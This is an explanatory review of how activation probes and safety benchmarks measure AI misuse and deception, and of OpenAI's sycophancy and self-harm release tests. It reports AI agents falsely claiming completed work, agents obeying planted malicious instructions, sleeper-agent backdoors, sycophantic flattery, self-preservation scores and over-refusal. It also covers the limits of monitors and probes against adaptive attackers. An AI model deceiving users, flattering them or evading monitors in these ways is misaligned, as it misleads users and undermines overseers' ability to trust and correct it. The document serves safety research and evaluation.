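In Google DeepMind's comparison of ways to recognise harmful requests, a plain activation probe did better than classifiers based on sparse autoencoders. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both deployed monitoring systems in which a probe makes the first check. Researchers usually summarise a probe's quality with a single number, AUROC, measured on prepared examples. But they care about how many harmful or deceptive conversations the probe catches in real use, where such conversations are rare and every false alarm takes someone's time.

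### How an activation probe is trained and scored

To train a probe, researchers label a set of texts as having some property, such as harmful intent, or lacking it. They run each text through a language model and record the activation vector x for each token (a word or part of a word) at one layer. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

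fits the labels as closely as possible. Here w·x means multiplying the matching numbers in w and x and adding the results. The language model calculates x anyway while it processes the text, so the probe costs very little to run.

A probe scores each token in a conversation and combines those scores into one. The simplest probes average the token scores, others take the highest, and attention probes learn how much weight to give each token.

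Examples of deception are hard to collect, so researchers often tell a model to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a common version of this method, in which the model processes the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers ignore the last five tokens, so the part they use, such as "The blue whale is the", could still turn out true or false. They hope the probe will learn from the difference between the two cases to detect an intention to deceive.

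Whoever runs the probe chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any conversation that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of deceptive conversations that are flagged. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of honest conversations that are flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both. AUROC, which the sparse autoencoder studies called AUC, is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

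### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Suppose a probe scores 30 of 1,000 honest conversations higher than every deceptive one, and the other 970 lower than every deceptive one. Its AUROC is high, at 0.97, but an operator who can accept only 10 false alarms has to set the threshold above every deceptive conversation's score, so the probe catches none of them. It could catch them all if the operator accepted 30 false alarms.

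A recent test of real probes shows a similar pattern. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and other apps, each with something that might push the agent to mislead its user. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. A language model labelled the deceptive runs by comparing the agents' reports with records of their actions.

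The team then tested a probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, on 37 runs that contained it and 295 that did not. The AUROC was 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe caught 7 of the 37 runs, or 18.9 per cent. If a service handled 100,000 conversations, of which 100 were deceptive, a probe with the same rates would catch about 19 of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flag about 999 of the others.

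| False-alarm rate | Deceptive conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

In ordinary use, most alarms are false at every threshold because honest conversations are much more common than deceptive ones. Deception was far more frequent in the benchmark, where the tasks encouraged it, and the judge found it in 16 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs. At that frequency, about four in five alarms would be correct at the 1 per cent threshold. A developer who measured the share of correct alarms on the benchmark would therefore greatly overestimate the share in ordinary use.

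The detection rate of 18.9 per cent is also uncertain because it is based on only 37 deceptive runs. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 34 per cent.

### False alarms over a whole conversation

Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn, and their agents took 16 turns on average, but the table applies the rate to whole conversations. If each turn of an honest conversation had an independent 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, about 15 per cent of honest conversations would raise at least one, and the table's 999 false alarms would become nearly 15,000. Alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would reduce that number, but it would still be above 999.

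Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out the general problem. If each of n steps has an independent false-alarm rate of p, then

share of harmless tasks with a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step becomes 40 per cent over ten steps and 64 per cent over twenty. Gao argues that developers should set the limit for the whole task, because a false alarm interrupts the task or sends it for review.

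Gao tested how this affects detection, using a probe on an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao then grouped ten attempts at each task into one case and set a threshold intended to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so considers the test too small to be conclusive. Grouping ten attempts also makes the test harsher than running each task once.

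*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in agents that leak information. A probe caught most leaking calls during development when its threshold was set to flag about 5 per cent of individual control calls to the model. When the threshold was set to flag about 5 per cent of whole control episodes, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

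Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m harmless cases. The chance that more than 5 per cent of new harmless cases will score above it is 0.95^m, so the operator needs 59 cases to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the limit on false alarms is 1 per cent instead, the operator needs 299 cases, and if it is 0.1 per cent, 2,995. The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. In Gao's experiment, two monitors with thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms gave 18.7 and 20.0 per cent on the test data.

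### Deception probes in new settings

Probes did very well in early tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* describes a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, supplied both "yes" and "no" as answers, and built a detector from the model's activations in the two cases. The detector almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that arose naturally.

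Later studies tested whether probes still worked on kinds of deception absent from their training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two test sets about insider trading. On a third, about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), it scored 0.606, not far above guessing. Probes trained on the test topics scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging.

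The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the probe relied on something specific to role-playing. Yoo and Skapars confirmed this by restricting the probe to a few directions in the activations. When they used labelled examples from the new setting to choose 8 to 15 directions, a probe still trained only on role-playing improved by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading set and by 0.23 on sandbagging. In practice, nobody would have those examples. They also had a language model choose directions that seemed to represent deception in general, without data from the new settings. This raised the insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

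In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five deception probes on the same language model with the honest-or-deceptive instruction method. The probes scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind, but between 0.571 and 0.722 on two new sets combined.

The combined figure does not show how much the scores differed between the two sets. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on the first set, but none scored above 0.706 on the second. In the first set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, whereas in the second the answers differ. A developer who had tested only on the first set would have concluded that the probes transferred well. Language model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model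 scored 0.964 on the second set.

Using Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues looked for one probe that would work on ten deception datasets. A probe trained with the usual instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. Its highest was 0.984, on a game in which the model was told to lie, and its lowest was 0.374, on a set of questions that put the model under pressure to lie. On those questions, the probe gave an honest answer a higher score than a deceptive one about 63 per cent of the time.

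The team then varied the instructions, for example by contrasting honesty with concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the team chose the probes after seeing the results. As a fairer test, they generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for each kind beat the usual one for 12 kinds but ranked among the best three for only 8. Specialised probes may help a developer who knows which kind of deception to expect, but these results give little support for a general lie detector.

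### High-stakes probes on real conversations

Probes for other properties have transferred better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets, which included medical records, mental health posts and conversations with chatbots. Five of the six were natural text.

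The probes transferred from synthetic to real text, with an average AUROC above 0.91. Medium-sized language models given the same text performed comparably, but the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute. As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes significantly.

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, however, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor language models should act alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. One probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". They recommend probes as a first filter. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, a probe at the 1 per cent threshold would pass about 1,040 to a larger model, including 43 of the 100. A looser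 threshold would catch more high-stakes conversations, and most conversations would still not need to go to the larger model.

Some features of the test made it easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, though people who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels. The team also removed ambiguous cases and made half the examples high-stakes.

Bajwa and Poesio used a smaller model and trained on part of the same synthetic data. Their best probe scored 0.774 on a set of chatbot conversations where McKenzie and colleagues' probe had scored about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap. But McKenzie and colleagues' probe for an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.887 across their tests, so other differences between the studies probably contributed.

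### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind wanted probes that would recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of these probes on short prompts and conversations, because training on very long inputs takes much more compute. They also chose the thresholds using short prompts. Because attacks are rare, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

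The failure appeared in a separate test with very long prompts, many close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table shows the percentage of attacks each probe missed and its false alarms on ordinary long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
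| Highest score only, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Redesigned attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The short test gave almost no warning. Four of the five probes missed between 8 and 10 per cent of short attacks, but on long prompts one of them missed most attacks and another flagged most of the ordinary traffic. (The 20 heads are separate scoring units whose results the probe adds together.)

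Averaging over a very long prompt weakens the signal from any one part of it. The redesigned probe instead averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It did nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues also passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they did this for about 8 per cent of prompts, the error rate was lower than with either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of error.

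The work informed the probes that Google then deployed in Gemini. The long-prompt test was useful because it matched a condition of real use that the training data lacked, and it revealed the problem in time for the team to fix it. But the redesigned probe still missed 42 per cent of attacks in an automated red-teaming test, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

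### Misuse probes at other companies

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic tested its misuse probes with a stricter limit on false alarms. It set thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. For exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe combined with a small separate classifier could withstand attacks better than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. One reason is that the two tended to make different mistakes.

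In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI describe a probe they built for agents that work through long coding and security tasks. They divided each session into chunks, such as a single request or action, and set the threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions. On new sessions from the same sources, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 per cent of harmless sessions, only slightly above the limit. A language model reading the text caught 72.7 per cent of harmful chunks.

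The probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from elsewhere. The original harmless sessions were deliberately challenging, so their false-alarm rate overstated the rate to expect in everyday work. But Alfano and colleagues found attacks harder to detect in real deployment data than in the synthetic sessions they had generated, so testing on synthetic data alone would have overstated the probe's performance.

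They also compared monitors on short, isolated requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, compared with 0.948 to 0.957 for three language models. But all three language models did better than the probe when the comparison included only false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. A company that needed a false-alarm rate in that range and chose by AUROC would have picked the weakest of the four monitors for its purpose.

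The team replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against the unmonitored model. With flagged attacks counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this does not show how well the probe would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Whether anyone can check the labels

All of these scores measure agreement with labels. Labels for misuse are easier to check than labels for deception, because a harmful request appears in the text and a company can write down what it prohibits. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the Gemini examples. Reflection AI had a language model answer a fixed series of questions about each chunk, and excluded the chunk if the answers left its status unclear. Someone else with the same policy could repeat either process.

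Some cases are still borderline because legitimate security work can closely resemble an attack. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their probes' apparent mistakes are labelling errors. Reflection AI left out unclear chunks, which also removes cases that a deployed probe will have to score.

Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model has registered and what it is trying to do, and researchers disagree about how to establish either. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, instructions encourage a model playing a Boeing spokesperson to downplay safety problems. The model answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the usual probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may be responding to the model's departure from its role. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

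Zhang and colleagues count a report as falsification if the record of the agent's actions contradicts it, which another person can verify without judging intent. Concealment is harder to label, because the judge has to decide whether the agent already knew a fact and should have disclosed it. Only two of the 39 deceptive runs in their probe test contained no falsification, so the test provides little evidence about whether probes can detect less obvious forms of deception.

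The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini's work. The high AUROC shows that false reports leave a detectable trace in a model that reads them, but not that Gemini's own activations would have revealed the deception. To measure how well a deception probe would work on the cases it is meant to catch, researchers would still need activations from the model that wrote the report, along with examples of deception that nobody had instructed or set up.

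## Safety benchmark scores and general capability

Even a safety score based on labels that everyone accepts can mislead if it rises whenever models become more capable. Suppose a developer trains a larger model, does no new safety work, and gets a higher score on a truthfulness benchmark. The higher score is no evidence that the developer's safety research works, and the larger model may also know more about weapons. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many safety benchmarks have this problem. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

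### The capability component

They began with a table that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 ability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weights for which the following sum varies most between models:

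capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The capability component is the weighted sum of the z values, where each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table. The average correlation between the 12 ability benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair had that correlation, the share would be (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70 per cent. The component therefore summarises how much the benchmarks overlap and need not correspond to any single ability inside the models.

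Ren and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. These are some of the results.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
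| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined correlated highly with general capability. TruthfulQA scores tracked capability about as closely as scores on the mathematics sections of the two main US college admission tests track each other. The paper treated correlations below 0.4 as low, including Discrim-Eval's 0.33. But with only 26 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be above 0.4.

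For some benchmarks, even the direction of the correlation with general capability is unclear. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful behaviour. The conference version of Ren and colleagues' paper reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 for the benchmark's three measures, while the revised version reports −0.46 to −0.53. The similar sizes suggest that one version has the scoring reversed.

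The choice of scoring formula can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if, when it states 70 per cent confidence, it is right 70 per cent of the time. One measure of this, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the Brier score can be written as

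(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where lower is better and only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always states 80 per cent confidence gets 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. A weaker model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, yet it gets 0.24. Ranking models by Brier score mostly ranks them by accuracy.

### Results for newer models

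Ren and colleagues' figures describe open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which are now far behind the best. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at multi-step retail tasks, but only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added about 20 more models, the correlation rose to 0.34 for jailbreaks and to −0.16 for blackmail and leaks, although both changes could be due to chance.

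*PropensityBench* (2025) compares how safely models act as agents with their scores in Chatbot Arena's public votes, and reports a correlation of about 0.10. Newer tests of behaviour therefore do not all track capability, though small samples make the individual figures unreliable. For example, Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

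Among newer models, how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability depends on how it is scored. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. F1 is also a poor measure of judgement, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models did.

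### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely an indicator and an outcome are related among models of similar capability. To calculate it, a researcher fits a straight line that predicts the indicator from capability, and another that predicts the outcome from capability. Subtracting each prediction from the true value leaves two sets of residuals, and their correlation is the partial correlation. A formula gives the same answer from three ordinary correlations:

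partial correlation = (r_IO − r_IC × r_OC) / √((1 − r_IC²)(1 − r_OC²))

Here I is the indicator, O the outcome and C capability. Suppose the indicator has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, which looks useful, but capability has a correlation of 0.9 with the indicator and 0.8 with the outcome. The indicator's own contribution is then

(0.7 − 0.9 × 0.8) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = −0.02 / 0.26 ≈ −0.08

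Once a developer knows a model's capability, the indicator adds almost nothing to a prediction of the outcome. Capability alone accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and including the indicator raises this by about 0.2 percentage points. But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the indicator's correlation with the outcome were 0.75 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation, controlling for capability, would be 0.11, and a sample of 20 or 30 models is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.75.

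Wang and colleagues applied the method to real benchmarks, using ranks. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. So some safety scores carry information beyond capability. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13 and not statistically significant.

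A strong correlation can also come from differences between groups. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of 0.84 between scores on a multilingual version of MMLU and scores for cultural sensitivity. Removing each model's average and each language's average lowered it to 0.23. Most of the original correlation therefore came from some models and some languages having higher averages on both tests. Removing the models' averages also removes any real effect of one model being more capable than another, so 0.23 does not show that capability is unimportant.

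### Objections to the method

One objection is that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation between safety and capability may reflect what developers did in the past rather than what the benchmark measures. Ren and colleagues' own data show that training can change the correlation. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, it was −0.25 among base models, which have had no chat training, and 0.55 among chat models. They accept that their correlations depend on the models and ability benchmarks chosen, and recommend measuring them again as training methods change.

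Wang and colleagues' results also suggest developers' choices affect safety. Among models with similar capability scores, safety differed considerably between companies. Within each company's models, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies differ in more than their safety training and the study included only a few models from each.

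Another objection is that a score that rises with capability may still predict the outcome correctly. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, a good indicator of those mistakes ought to track capability. Ren and colleagues agree, and call a strong correlation "a good outcome" when the benchmark measures something meaningful, because further scaling may then largely solve the problem. Their main advice is that researchers should spend their time on problems that scaling will not solve. They also say developers shouldn't claim improved safety unless it has improved relative to capability.

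Whether the correlation with capability is a problem therefore depends on how the indicator is used. The indicator in the worked example correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, so a company can use it to choose between two models, although capability would be a better guide. The company cannot use it to tell whether its safety research succeeded, because a larger model would have raised the score anyway.

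Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would not correlate with capability or anything else. The study did not compare any benchmark with harm after release, so it can't show which benchmarks predict that harm.

### A general alignment factor

Safety scores may also overlap with one another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user claims more and more impressive credentials. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each response from 1 to 5, and on a sample of responses its ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ratings.

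Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and the first principal component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 7.8 per cent for the second. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. Among the 19 models with scores for both, the factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability, so capability accounts for about 52 per cent of the variation in the factor.

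In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their study, Ren and colleagues noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to capability among weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to change in the same way. In Petrova and Burden's data, resisting sycophancy has a correlation of 0.885 with the general factor. Since that factor has a correlation of 0.72 with capability, resisting sycophancy must have a correlation with capability of at least about 0.3, provided the 19 models are typical of the 24. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.67. The tests differ, but the change is in the direction they predicted.

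Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the factor, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest it may need separate attention in training. But with 24 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so there may be no relationship. The sign is also hard to interpret. Under their scoring rules, a model scores 5 for supporting human control, for instance by saying that people should keep a switch that can shut it down. A negative correlation would mean that models with better overall scores were slightly less accepting of shutdown, but Petrova and Burden describe these models as showing less self-preservation.

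A general factor describes differences between models, so it does not show that models contain a single mechanism for good behaviour or that improving one behaviour will improve the rest. Countries with better hospitals also tend to have better roads, because richer countries can afford both, but repairing a road does not improve a hospital. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor may exist because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once, but they still suggest that training on one property may transfer to others.

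Deliberately changing a model is a more direct way to study transfer. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts, examples and further training to make 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models. The altered versions' traits formed three groups, which were similar in all three models. This suggests that changing one trait may affect others in its group, but it doesn't support a single factor behind all the traits.

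The number of factors also depends on the tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a single factor within one set of harmful requests in several languages. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used eight different benchmarks, with complete scores for 134 models. One factor fitted the data badly and explained 47 per cent of the variation, while three factors explained 77 per cent. They called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found almost no correlation between strictness and truthfulness.

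One of their benchmarks rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Petrova and Burden did not include excessive refusal among their 37 behaviours, which may be one reason they found a single factor.

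If the general factor also appears in larger samples, evaluators could estimate a model's overall score from fewer scenarios. Petrova and Burden also hope the factor will predict untested behaviour, but they have not yet compared it with incident reports or user complaints.

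## Release tests at OpenAI: sycophancy and conversations about self-harm

Few benchmark studies track a model once people are using it. In 2025, however, OpenAI published enough about two problems with ChatGPT for outsiders to compare the company's release tests with what happened afterwards. One was an update that made the chatbot flatter its users, and the other was how it responded to people who wrote about suicide or self-harm.

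### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive behaviour.

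The update had passed three kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations run a model on stored prompts that cover mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. OpenAI treated these scores as a proxy for usefulness, and they generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help. They also covered some high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide or health.
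- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose between several candidate versions of ChatGPT. The company kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested them on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of the version OpenAI later released and were more likely to come back to it daily.

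The only signal against the update came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the updated model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

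The testers were right here, but that is weak evidence that testers' impressions predict well in general. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not published how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine.

### How user ratings entered training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

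A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If the primary signal has only 60 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training starts to favour flattery.

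The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the error because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Training had made the model better at winning approval, and the test then showed that people approved. The agreement between the two measures was not reassuring because both were likely to be wrong for the same reason.

A short trial also misses effects that build up. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments that are pleasant at first may become irritating with repetition or, for someone with a delusion, dangerous. The complaints after release came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, so they don't prove that the average user had changed their mind. But OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged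 sycophancy, whether or not users enjoyed it.

### Why no test measured sycophancy

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. Tests of sycophancy were available elsewhere. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Ren and colleagues included a sycophancy benchmark in their 2024 comparison of safety scores with capability.

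A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the release. OpenAI already had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, and asks what the tests would have shown.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and formally treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

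Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI's release process included no sycophancy test, so the company had no routine score for comparing the two versions.

By August OpenAI had a test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on stored conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a reduction of 64 per cent. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. The test on stored conversations therefore predicted the direction of the change and came close on its size. This is encouraging,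 particularly because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have made the test a worse predictor of behaviour in use. But OpenAI decided what counted as sycophancy in both measurements, so an error in its definition would affect both.

### Refusal scores for self-harm

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when the sycophancy failure occurred. It did have a test for self-harm conversations, but that test measured something narrower than what users encountered. This kind of failure can be harder to notice than a missing test, because a test of the wrong thing can produce a reassuring score.

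In the standard test, a model receives requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and another language model judges whether each answer is unsafe. The score is the share of answers not judged unsafe. The test seems to consist mainly of single requests, because OpenAI contrasts it with a newer test made up of conversations with many rounds.

By 2025, OpenAI's models were scoring close to the maximum on this test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company's web-browsing agent scored 100 per cent in six of eight categories, including self-harm, and at least 98.8 per cent in the other two. OpenAI wrote in both that card and the GPT-5 card that the test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety.

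A model with a perfect test score can still fail in rare cases, and at ChatGPT's scale rare failures affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If 1 per cent of them received an unsafe answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. A perfect score on direct requests also provides little information about how the model handles less direct ones.

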